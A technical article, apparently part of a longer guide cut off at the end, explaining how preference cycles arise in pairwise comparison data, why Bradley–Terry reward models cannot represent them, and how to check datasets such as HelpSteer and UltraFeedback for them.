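# Detecting and repairing preference cycles before fitting a reward model

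## What a reward model assumes, and what a preference cycle is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. Developers now use it as one of several stages after a model's initial training on text. The RLHF Book, an online textbook by Nathan Lambert, divides the method into three steps: teach a language model to follow instructions, collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, then use the reward model to improve the language model. A reward model takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the scalar reward, so all responses to a prompt fall into one order, from the highest number to the lowest.

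Comparisons do not always fit a single ranking. Raters may prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is a preference cycle, a chain of preferences that returns to its start, and it cannot be reproduced by giving each response a single score. Training on such data still produces scores, and the standard training loss includes no check for cycles.

### From a comparison to a reward

Lambert gives a typical comparison in *Lecture 2* of the course that goes with the book. The prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One response explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, while the other vaguely mentions light and the atmosphere and calls it basically physics. An annotator picks the first. The annotator can be a person or an AI judge, which is a language model that labels which of two responses is better. Some interfaces collect more than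 a choice between the two (raters for early versions of Claude used an eight-point scale), but Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* that almost everyone reduces the annotator's answer to a chosen and a rejected response before training.

Getting from these records to scores takes an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928; Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the model puts the probability that a rater prefers A at

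$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A gap of 0.69 gives two thirds, and a gap of 2.2 gives nine tenths. Only the gap counts, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. Solving the formula for the gap gives the form that matters most for cycles:

$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = r_A - r_B.$$

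The left-hand side is the log-odds of preferring A to B. Under Bradley–Terry, then, log-odds are differences of scores and nothing else.

In practice a neural network supplies the scores. The common design takes a language model and adds a small layer that turns its final internal state into one number. Training looks for the network settings under which the recorded choices are most probable, which is the same as making this loss small on average over all pairs:

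$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

The loss is 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 above the rejected one, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 2.13 when the chosen response scores 2 below. Minimizing the loss raises the scores of chosen responses and lowers those of rejected ones, most strongly for pairs that the current scores rank incorrectly.

The fitted reward then steers the language model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the standard objective: make the expected reward high, minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the model that training started from. (The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) The best policy under this objective has a closed form,

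$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $x$ the prompt and $y$ the response. The exponential makes small score gaps matter. Suppose raters prefer A to B two times in three, so that the gap is log 2, and suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. The optimum multiplies the starting model's odds of producing A rather than B by $2^{10}$, about a thousand. A mild majority among raters becomes a near-certainty in behaviour, and so does a mild error in the scores. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves, but Raheja and Pochhi observe that it keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption. Cycles are a problem there too.

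### Why scores cannot go round in a circle

Preferences are transitive when preferring A to B and B to C implies preferring A to C. Transitivity is one of the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1947 utility theorem, which shows that a single utility function can represent any preferences that satisfy the axioms. Lambert says RLHF relies on this theorem to justify a scalar reward, but he thinks essentially none of the axioms hold in RLHF. He calls Bradley–Terry "a useful approximation."

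It helps to draw the data. The comparison graph of a prompt has a point for each response and, for each compared pair, an arrow from the preferred response to the other. Where a pair has many labels, the arrow follows the majority. A preference cycle is a route along the arrows that comes back to where it began. Go once round a loop of three and add up the score differences:

$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0.$$

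Each score appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum is zero whatever the scores are. If raters usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, an accurate model would need all three bracketed differences to be positive, but then their sum could not be zero. The same contradiction arises in a preference loop of any length. A bigger network does not help, because the scores cancel however they are computed. Replacing the curve $\sigma$ does not help either, as long as the probability is still an increasing function of the score difference.

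Suppose raters give twenty labels to each of three pairs, and they prefer A to B by 18 to 2, B to C by 16 to 4, and C to A by 11 to 9. A reward gap of log 9 between A and B reproduces the first count, and a gap of log 4 between B and C reproduces the second. These add up to a gap of log 36 between A and C, which means that A should beat C about 97 times in 100, but in the labels A beats C only 9 times in 20.

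### The exact condition is stricter than having no cycle

A preference cycle is the most visible way for the Bradley–Terry model to fail, but not the only one. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves that if the comparison graph is connected and no probability is exactly 0 or 1, scores that reproduce every preference probability exist if and only if the log-odds around every loop sum to zero. The log-odds of an edge change sign when the loop follows it in reverse.

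One half of the proof is the cancellation above. For the other half, we give one response a score of zero and follow the graph's edges outward, subtracting the log-odds of each step to get the next score. This fails only if two routes to the same response yield different scores. The two routes form a loop, and if the log-odds around that loop sum to zero, the scores match.

Good proposed this condition in 1955 as the transitivity of odds, which requires the odds of A over C to equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. Luce and Suppes wrote it as a product rule, which Hamilton and colleagues explain in terms of chance. If each of the three pairs gets one label, then under Bradley–Terry the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A is exactly as probable as the reverse cycle. If the true probability of each link in that cycle is instead two thirds, the cycle has probability 8/27 and its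 reverse has probability 1/27, and the log-odds around the cycle sum to 3 log 2, about 2.08.

Two conditions are weaker than a perfect Bradley–Terry fit but still rule out cycles. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if raters prefer A to B at least half the time, and B to C at least half the time, they also prefer A to C at least half the time. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), a paper on random choice, describes this as transitivity of the relation "usually preferred". Strong stochastic transitivity requires, under the same conditions, that the probability of preferring A to C be at least as large as the larger of the other two probabilities. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, also lists a moderate form, which uses the smaller of the two instead. Every Bradley–Terry model satisfies the strong form, but preferences can satisfy the strong form without fitting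 a Bradley–Terry model. The differences between these conditions can be seen by fixing the probability of preferring A to B at 0.80 and B to C at 0.70, then varying the probability of preferring A to C.

| A over C | Log-odds around the loop | Cycle | Weak form | Strong form | Exact Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.903 | 0 | no | holds | holds | yes |
| 0.85 | 0.50 | no | holds | holds | no |
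| 0.60 | 1.83 | no | holds | fails | no |
| 0.40 | 2.64 | yes | fails | fails | no |

When A beats C with probability 0.60, the responses can still be ranked A, then B, then C, so the weak form holds. The strong form fails because 0.60 is below 0.80. Bradley–Terry requires this probability to be about 0.90, so even at 0.85, where the strong form holds, no scores match all three probabilities.

So a dataset free of cycles can still fail to fit the model, and an exact fit is very unlikely for larger sets of responses. In *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) count $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise probabilities for $n$ responses, but only $n-1$ free scores in the model. With ten responses, there are 45 probabilities and 9 free scores, so the data must meet 36 independent loop conditions to fit exactly.

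Some ways of collecting data satisfy all the Bradley–Terry assumptions by construction. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley–Terry fits exactly if the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently from two separate distributions, a "good" generator and a "bad" one. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the good generator to its probability under the bad one. The fit results from the design of the dataset, so it would hold even if people who compared the same responses side by side had cyclic preferences.

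Some papers use the word "represent" more loosely. According to *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), a reward model fails to represent human preferences if and only if a Condorcet cycle exists, meaning a cycle that majority voting can produce even if each rater is consistent. This does not contradict Xing, because it concerns only which response wins each pair, and any scores in the right order capture that. Bradley–Terry training fits how often each response wins, and a poor fit can produce a wrong ranking even without a cycle. Xing constructs an example with three responses in which the majority is correct on every pair but the fitted ranking is wrong.

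*Boundedly rational expected utility theory* cites Rieskamp and colleagues, who found little evidence that human choices violate the weak form and plenty of evidence that they violate the strong form. That would make outright cycles the rarer problem. But the evidence comes from research on choice, where the options are often lotteries, and it may not carry over to comparisons of long texts by a pool of raters or an AI judge.

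### Label cycles and population cycles

The conditions above are about probabilities, which nobody can observe directly because a dataset holds a finite number of labels. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) therefore uses separate symbols for the probability that one item beats another and the share of recorded comparisons that it won. For a reward model, the probability is the share an item would win if unlimited labels were collected from the same pool of raters under the same instructions.

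A label cycle is a cycle in the collected labels. A population cycle is a cycle in the underlying probabilities, so collecting more labels would not remove it. Either can occur without the other. In the twenty-label case, the cycle depends on C beating A by 11 to 9. If raters actually prefer A to C 55 per cent of the time, C will still win a majority of twenty labels about one time in four, and the labels will then contain a cycle that the underlying probabilities do not.

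With fewer labels, a cycle in the data is weak evidence of a cycle in the population. Suppose raters have no preference among three responses, and each pair gets one label. Two of the eight equally likely outcomes are cycles, so a cycle appears 25 per cent of the time by chance. Now suppose the population does have a cycle, with two thirds of raters preferring A to B, two thirds preferring B to C, and two thirds preferring C to A. One label per pair then shows a cycle, in one direction or the other, a third of the time, which is only slightly more often than when raters have no preference.

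Disagreement about a single pair is different from a cycle. If two raters out of twenty prefer B to A, that doesn't create a loop among responses. The Bradley–Terry model allows for some disagreement, and if all the labels in a small dataset agreed with one ranking, the best-fitting scores would grow without bound. Ties can also break transitivity. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and A and C are exactly even, Toyoda's definition counts weak stochastic transitivity as violated, because no ranking, even one with ties, has that pattern. When a pair splits as closely as 11 to 9, the true preference could favor either response or be exactly even.

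These distinctions set an order of work for someone with comparison data. The first step is to check whether the dataset could show a cycle, which it cannot if each prompt has only two responses. The next steps are to find any cycles, test whether they are more than labelling noise, and measure how much of the preference data they make up. The options are then to fit the reward model anyway, delete labels, separate the sources of disagreement, or use a model that can represent a cycle. Some cycles may remain, and someone then has to decide how the trained system should handle them.

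## How cycles get into comparison data

A cycle in a dataset can have at least five causes: raters make random mistakes, a single rater weighs several criteria, the dataset pools raters who disagree, the setting changes between comparisons, or raters have no settled preference to report. These causes need different repairs, and the different traces they leave in the data help identify which repair to use. Some traces are visible only if the dataset records who gave each label and under what conditions.

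### Random mistakes

Suppose every rater ranks A over B over C, but sometimes misreads a response or clicks the wrong button. As long as each label is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority on every pair will match the true order once there are enough labels. Random mistakes therefore cannot produce a population cycle, but they can produce label cycles. With a 10 per cent error rate and one label per pair, a cycle appears about 9 per cent of the time. Cycles with this cause can be recognised because they disappear when more people label the same pairs.

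### Three responses, two ways to a cycle

A small example illustrates the next two causes. Three responses to the same prompt have the following scores for accuracy, clarity and brevity, where 3 is best.

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A single rater can produce a cycle by picking whichever response wins on more criteria. For example, A might beat B on accuracy and brevity, B might beat C on accuracy and clarity, and C might beat A on clarity and brevity. The rater then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A every time, so collecting more labels from this rater only confirms the cycle.

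Suppose three raters each care about one criterion. The accuracy rater ranks the responses A, B, C, the clarity rater ranks them B, C, A, and the brevity rater ranks them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Their pooled labels therefore form a Condorcet cycle, with two thirds of the raters supporting each preference.

A dataset that pools all raters' labels contains a cycle in both cases. If it keeps rater identities, we can tell the two cases apart, because the single rater's own labels contain the cycle and the labels of each of the three specialists do not.

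### One rater who compares criterion by criterion

All three responses in the example have a total score of 6. A rater who added up the scores would call them tied, and a rater who added them with unequal weights would get a ranking without a cycle. The cycle comes from comparing the responses one criterion at a time and treating the gaps between scores unevenly.

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, made this exact. In his "additive difference model", a person takes the gap between two options on each attribute, converts each gap into an advantage or disadvantage with some increasing function $\phi_i$, and adds up the results. The person prefers $x$ to $y$ when

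$$\sum_i \phi_i\big(u_i(x) - u_i(y)\big) > 0,$$

where $u_i(x)$ is the value of $x$ on attribute $i$. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, these preferences are transitive only if every $\phi_i$ is linear. A linear function lets the sum separate into a total for $x$ minus a total for $y$, which is just a scalar reward. With two attributes the condition is looser (the two functions must match up to a change of units), and with one attribute there is never a cycle.

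The example shows how this works. Each pair of responses sets two leads of one point against a single lead of two points. If the rater uses the same function $\phi$ for all three criteria, the choice depends on whether $2\phi(1)$ is larger than $\phi(2)$. A rater for whom the second point of a gap matters less than the first prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A rater who finds big gaps disproportionately important has the reverse cycle. Only exact proportionality gives the tie. (The example is balanced on a knife edge, which is why any bend in $\phi$ is enough. If A led clearly on total score, a slight bend would change nothing.)

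Tversky's experiments used a more extreme kind of unevenness, a rule that ignores small differences on the main attribute. His illustration is an employer who thinks intelligence matters far more than experience but doesn't trust an IQ gap of less than 3 points. The employer hires the brighter candidate when the gap is larger and the more experienced one otherwise. If each candidate in a line is slightly brighter and clearly less experienced than the one before, the employer prefers the earlier candidate in every neighbouring pair, but prefers the last candidate over the first once the small gaps add up to more than 3 points.

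Tversky built five gambles to provoke this pattern. Gamble a paid $5.00 with probability 7/24, and each later gamble paid 25 cents less and won with probability 1/24 more, down to gamble e, which paid $4.00 with probability 11/24. Participants saw the payoff as a number but the probability as the shaded part of a disc, so a difference of 1/24 was hard to see. Tversky expected people to choose between adjacent gambles by payoff, and between a and e by probability.

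Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took a preliminary test, and Tversky kept the eight whose answers leaned towards the predicted pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair 20 times. The first participant chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but a over e only 15 per cent. Six of the eight had majority choices that violated weak stochastic transitivity, and Tversky's statistical test rejected weak stochastic transitivity for five. In an interview afterwards, one participant described the rule almost exactly. When asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, the participant didn't think so but was unsure.

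The second experiment is closer to judging responses. Thirty-six students chose between college applicants described by scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky again used a first session to select participants, this time 15, and fitted the spacing of the applicants to each person's apparent threshold. Cycles made up 31 per cent of the triples, compared with 20 per cent expected from noisy but transitive choosers. None of the participants had noticed their cycles. When shown the record, one suspected a mistake, then called the rule behind the choices reasonable.

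Tversky wanted to know whether reliable cycles could be produced at all, and said that the experiments did not address whether people's preferences are transitive in general. The pattern was less common when the steps in probability were larger. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 showed it with the original gambles but only 6 did with the larger steps. He also expected layout to matter. Showing options one at a time should encourage people to judge each as a whole, while showing them attribute by attribute should encourage people to compare the differences on each attribute. If he was right, raters are more likely to produce cycles when they compare two responses one criterion at a time than when they score each response separately.

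### Was it really one person with a cycle?

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argued that Tversky's participants could have been more like the three specialists than like the single rater who counts criteria. In their example, an adviser chooses between two places to meet a student. Over many meetings, she chooses the alumni centre over the library two thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two thirds of the time. She always picks the place closest to where she has just taught, and she teaches in three different buildings. Her ranking is consistent at each meeting, and the cycle appears only when her choices are added up.

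So they proposed a different test. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three links of a cycle. Any mixture of consistent rankings, whether it comes from several people or from one person at several times, must therefore satisfy

$$P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) + P(C \succ A) \le 2.$$

This is one form of the triangle inequality. The three specialists exactly reach the limit, since three times two thirds is 2. For up to five options, some mixture of strict rankings reproduces the choice probabilities if and only if these inequalities hold for every triple.

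Tversky's participants do much better on this test. The first one chose a over c 70 per cent of the time, c over e 60 per cent and e over a 85 per cent, which adds up to 2.15. That is over the limit, but with 20 choices per pair the excess could easily be chance. The test over all the triples together gave a p-value of 0.34. Six of the eight participants exceeded the limit somewhere, but Regenwetter and colleagues count only one significant violation (a second was borderline). They then repeated the experiment with 18 students and no preselection, using updated payoffs and two new sets of gambles. Only one student violated the inequalities significantly, in two of the three sets.

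In the twenty-label case from the previous section, the three shares are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.55, which add up to 2.25. If those shares were exact, no pool of consistent raters could have produced them. Random mistakes that affect all raters equally would not explain them either, because such mistakes only pull the shares in a cycle closer to one half. But the shares are far from exact, because each pair has only 20 labels.

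Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that the evidence for cycles was weak, but objected that the new test, much like the old one, analyzes each pair separately and discards the information about which answers came together. His example is two imaginary people who each answer all three questions 100 times.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent rankings A-B-C, C-A-B, B-C-A | 33, 33, 34 times | never |
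| Cycle A over B over C over A | never | 66 times |
| The reverse cycle | never | 34 times |
| A over B | 66% | 66% |
| B over C | 67% | 66% |
| C over A | 67% | 66% |

On every occasion, the first person's answers are consistent and the second person's form a cycle. Their pair totals are almost identical, and both pass the triangle inequality. Passing therefore shows only that consistent rankings could explain the totals, not that they do. To tell the two people apart, you need each person's answers to all three pairs from the same sitting.

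Birnbaum also doubted the assumption that a person's repeated choices are independent. In the data of Regenwetter and colleagues, 15 of the 18 students gave more similar answers in blocks of trials that were closer together, as if their preferences drifted during the experiment. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) answered in *Reply* that a later pair of his independence tests had unknown error rates. The two sides still largely agreed that few people have truly cyclic preferences. Birnbaum preferred a model in which people have true preferences, possibly cyclic ones, and make errors when reporting them. An earlier experiment analysed that way suggested that about 1 per cent of participants had truly cyclic preferences on one triple of gambles.

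Later work has found more cycles than that. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around a known paradox in which the first of three lotteries will probably pay more than the second, the second more than the third, and the third more than the first. Someone who picks whichever lottery will probably pay more has cyclic preferences, much like the rater who counts criteria. Cycles could be the most common pattern of answers in their experiment. Birnbaum (2021) tested this design by repeating each choice 60 times. Most people were consistent, but 7 of 22 showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time.

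*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough reanalysis of Tversky's own design. It compares models that predict cycles with models that rule them out, using data on 116 people from his experiment and four replications. For about 35 per cent of them, the data strongly supported a model that violates weak stochastic transitivity. For about 23 per cent, the supported model also violated the triangle inequality, so not even a mixture of consistent rankings could explain their choices. These percentages understate the rate among people who were fully tested, because the 116 include 26 whom the original experimenters screened out before full testing. However, some of the remaining people had been selected because they leaned towards cycles. In the replication by Regenwetter's group, which did not select participants, the corresponding counts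 were 4 and 1 out of 18.

Ranyard and colleagues also found that most people whose choices formed cycles were not following Tversky's threshold rule. A model in which people weigh the gap in probability against the gap in payoff, with no cut-off, usually fitted better. This is consistent with Tversky's more general theorem, under which cycles need only some curvature in how people treat gaps. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (*Psychological Review*, 2026) links transitive choice to judging each option as a whole, but describes violations of transitivity as rare and disputed.

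It seems fairly safe to say that a minority of people have real preference cycles, and that experimenters find these cycles mainly by designing options to produce them. Language model responses differ on many more attributes than a two-number gamble, so cycles have more ways to arise. But sampled responses aren't chosen to make every trade-off close, and a plainly wrong response will lose to the others however the rater weighs their differences.

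### Pooling raters who disagree

With several raters, nobody needs an unusual decision rule. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) includes a simulation of all the ways a population could be divided among the six possible rankings of three responses. About 6 per cent of the divisions gave a majority cycle. The main result concerns larger sets of responses. With at least three raters and $n$ responses, the probability of a Condorcet cycle is at least

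$$1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

for positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, so it approaches certainty exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

To see why, suppose three raters each rank the responses completely at random. Three responses form a majority cycle only if the raters hold the three rankings of the specialists in the example, one each, or the three rankings that produce the reverse cycle. That happens in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or 1 in 18. If a larger set of responses is divided into separate groups of three, the groups are independent, so the chance that none contains a cycle is 17/18 raised to the power of the number of groups. The probability of a cycle is therefore at least 15 per cent with 9 responses, at least 43 per cent with 30, and above 99 per cent with 300. These are minimums because responses from different groups can also form cycles.

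How much weight a developer should give the theorem depends on its assumptions about raters. The first is that every rater has a strict ranking of all the responses, with no ties or cycles in their own preferences. Real raters are less consistent than this, and relaxing the assumption would hardly make cycles rarer.

The second assumption is about where the rankings come from, and it matters more. The simplest version of the theorem uses completely random rankings, so no response is better than any other. The more general version uses the Luce model, which gives each response a positive weight. A rater draws first place with probability proportional to weight, then draws second place from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. Better responses can have larger weights, but all the weights must lie between two fixed limits however many responses there are. A growing set must therefore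 contain more and more responses of nearly equal quality. If quality is more spread out, cycles become much rarer. If responses A, B and C have weights of 100, 10 and 1, a rater prefers A to B ten times in eleven, and B to C equally often. The chance that three raters form a cycle is then about 1 in 14,000, compared with 1 in 18 when the weights are equal. The theorem still holds with such weights, but its constants become so small that it needs an enormous number of responses.

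Cycles can also appear when the number of raters stays fixed while the number of responses grows. Under the Luce model, the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers A to B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the logarithm of the weight as the reward. The population that supplies the raters therefore has no cycles, and a scalar reward describes its pairwise preferences perfectly. The cycles exist only in the small panel drawn from it. If the responses stay fixed and have different weights, the cycles disappear as more raters join.

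Whether these cycles are real depends on whose preferences the labels are meant to represent. If the aim is to satisfy only the three or five people on the panel, their majority preference is cyclic, and asking them again won't help. If the panel stands in for the public, the cycle is a sampling accident, and the theorem is more a reason to avoid small panels than an impossibility result for reward models.

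The Luce model also omits the cause of the cycle in the three-response example. It assumes that all raters draw from the same distribution, but real raters may fall into camps, such as those who want accuracy and those who want brevity. Camps of similar size can produce a cycle in the population's preferences, which recruiting more raters won't remove. The theorem therefore probably overstates how often near-random disagreement matters, and it gives no estimate of how often disagreement between camps does.

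When a cycle comes from pooling different raters' labels, each rater's own labels are consistent and the majority for each preference in the cycle is fairly small. In a cycle of three responses, the share of labels supporting each preference can average at most two thirds, so a three-response cycle with 80 per cent support for each preference must have some other cause.

### Settings that change between comparisons

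A single rater can produce a cycle, as the adviser in the story did when her circumstances changed. This can happen when the rater's instructions stress accuracy one week, clarity the next and brevity the week after. If the comparisons are in random order, the rater judges each pair equally often under each set of instructions, and the totals form the same two-thirds cycle as the three specialists' did. Rater identities don't help explain this cycle, because the labels look consistent only when sorted by the version of the instructions.

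Cycles can be stronger when the criterion raters use depends on the pair. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, find that the literature explains cycles either by a mixture of consistent orders or by the attributes of the particular match-up. The three-response example can also illustrate the second explanation. Suppose A and B make conflicting factual claims, so raters compare them on accuracy and choose A. B and C make the same claims but C is harder to follow, so raters compare them on clarity and choose B. C and A differ most visibly in length, so raters compare them on brevity and choose C. All raters then agree on every pair, and every link in the cycle is at 100 per cent. The limit of two thirds does not apply, because the ranking raters use now depends on which pair they are comparing.

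Presentation order can create a cycle even when the responses are equally good. Suppose raters choose whichever response comes first 60 per cent of the time. If the software always shows A before B, B before C and C before A, then A will beat B, B will beat C and C will beat A, each about 60 per cent of the time, and collecting more labels the same way will only make the cycle look more certain. Randomising the order restores an even split for each pair. Tversky randomised the left and right positions of his gambles, so order is unlikely to explain his results. In a preference dataset, one can check for this effect by showing some pairs in both orders and seeing whether the preferred response changes.

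The wording of the question is harder to control. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each rater can give the same answer when asked twice, so a repeat test doesn't reveal the problem. They disagree in the same way as the three specialists, but a clearer question may be part of the remedy.

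### Raters with no settled preference

Ghafouri and colleagues raise the more basic worry that some labels don't reflect a preference at all. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. The usual labelling task makes this worse by requiring annotators to pick a winner. Regenwetter and colleagues likewise criticise Tversky's design because participants could not say that two gambles were equally good, and majority cycles are especially likely to arise by chance when choices are close to 50–50.

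Ghafouri and colleagues measured how often people's judgements were unstable in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets in which people scored content. They used an automatic measure of text similarity to find cases where the same person had rated two very similar items, and called the person inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. The scores differed by that much in 136 of 683 cases (19.9 per cent) in PRISM, which includes exact repeats, and in 240 of 673 cases (35.7 per cent) in PluriHarms, where people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

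One person in PRISM saw the same exchange of greetings three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. One person in PluriHarms gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it. The overall PluriHarms figure is harder to interpret because it comes from only seven pairs of prompts. By the paper's own analysis, four of those pairs differ in how harmful they are, so a gap in their scores could be correct. On the three pairs that meant the same thing, about 29 per cent of the scores differed by more than 15 points, and 17 per cent by more than 30.

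When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Raters with below-median inconsistency gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the rest, so the removal pushed verdicts towards harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that the inconsistency is biased towards leniency. Part of the difference may come from how inconsistency is measured, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

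The study is about unstable ratings of single items and doesn't measure cycles. Scores that a person gives at one moment always form an order, so they can't contain a cycle. But the instability is a reason to expect inconsistent choices when raters compare such items in pairs. If the person who rated the greeting 10, 50 and 100 had compared it each time with a response they always rated 60, the greeting would have lost twice and won once, though neither response had changed.

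If a rater's answers vary at random, the variation acts like labelling mistakes, and any cycles it causes should fade as more labels are collected. If the answers vary with the wording or order of the questions, the variation acts like a changing setting, and the cycles can persist. Asking the same rater the same question again, once unchanged and once reworded or with the responses swapped, helps distinguish the two cases. Most preference datasets contain no such repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because these datasets allow this comparison, but they leave open whether removing unstable raters would produce a better reward model.

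## Checking whether a dataset can show cycles at all

Preference datasets lack repeated questions, but a more basic gap is that many of them could not show a cycle even if every rater had cyclic preferences. For a cycle to be visible, raters must compare at least three responses to the same prompt in a loop, such as A with B, B with C, and C with A. If nobody compares C with A, labels of A over B and B over C are consistent with a ranking, even if the raters would prefer C to A.

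### Counting the loops

Take the comparison graph of one prompt and ignore which way the arrows point. A loop is a route along the compared pairs that returns to its start without using any pair twice. The number of independent loops is

$$L = m - n + c,$$

where $m$ is the number of different pairs that raters compared, $n$ is the number of responses, and $c$ is the number of connected pieces. Two responses are in the same piece if a chain of comparisons links them.

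The formula works because the count starts at zero and rises only when a new compared pair closes a loop. With no comparisons, every response is its own piece, so the count is $0 - n + n = 0$. Adding a pair that links two separate pieces raises $m$ by one and lowers $c$ by one, so the count stays the same. Adding a pair within an existing piece closes a loop and raises only $m$, so the count rises by one.

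| Comparisons for one prompt | Pairs | Responses | Pieces | Independent loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Chain of four (A–B, B–C, C–D) | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Ring of four (the chain plus D–A) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| All pairs among four | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| All pairs among eight | 28 | 8 | 1 | 21 |

Comparing all six pairs among four responses gives seven loops, four with three responses and three with four. If the log-odds sum to zero around the three three-response loops that include response A, they also sum to zero around the other four loops, so only three of the seven conditions are independent. Labeling one pair twenty times gives good evidence about that pair but adds no loops.

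The choice of which pairs to compare strongly affects whether a dataset can show cycles. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes training in which an AI judge compares the model's own responses to each prompt. There are 16 responses per prompt, so comparing every pair would take 120 comparisons. To save computing, the method arranges the responses in a ring and compares each one only with the next, which takes 16 comparisons. The ring has a single loop, so it shows a cycle only if all 16 preferences point the same way round. A judge that chose at random would produce that pattern about once in 32,768 prompts. If the same judge compared every pair, a quarter of all triples would be cycles on average.

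*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) replaces the ring with a star, in which the judge compares every response with one fixed response from another model. A star has no loops, so it cannot show a cycle however inconsistent the judge is. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a similar star around a randomly chosen response, also to avoid comparing every pair. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) does compare every pair.

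### The HelpSteer datasets

Lambert describes NVIDIA's HelpSteer series as the largest recent release of human preference data for language models. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, counted the loops among the compared responses in two of its training sets. HelpSteer2 has 6,765 prompts, and 6,764 of them have one distinct pair of responses. The remaining prompt has two pairs with no response in common, so the dataset has no loops. HelpSteer3 has 22,756 prompts, of which 22,112 have one distinct pair and 644 have more. Only one of those 644 has a loop, and it may not be a preference cycle because the count ignores which response in each pair was preferred.

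Khorasani and colleagues removed ties before counting, about 22 per cent of the HelpSteer2 records and 6 per cent of the HelpSteer3 records. Some of those ties could have closed a cycle. This is unlikely to matter for HelpSteer2, since *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that almost all of its prompts have only two responses. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that three to five raters labelled each HelpSteer2 pair, but their labels can only show disagreement about that pair.

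A search for cycles in the HelpSteer2 training data will therefore find none. Because this would be true even if every rater had chosen at random, the result is not evidence that the raters were consistent.

### Pairs that come from scores or rankings

A dataset can have many loops and still be unable to show a cycle. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built a widely used dataset of the same name from 63,967 prompts with four responses each. They had GPT-4 score every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To train their reward model, they averaged the four scores and turned the averages into 340,025 pairs. By the formula above, these pairs form at least 148,000 independent loops, but none can contain a cycle, because the averages put each prompt's responses in order. GPT-4 never had to pick a winner between two responses, so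 the data cannot show whether its choices would have been cyclic.

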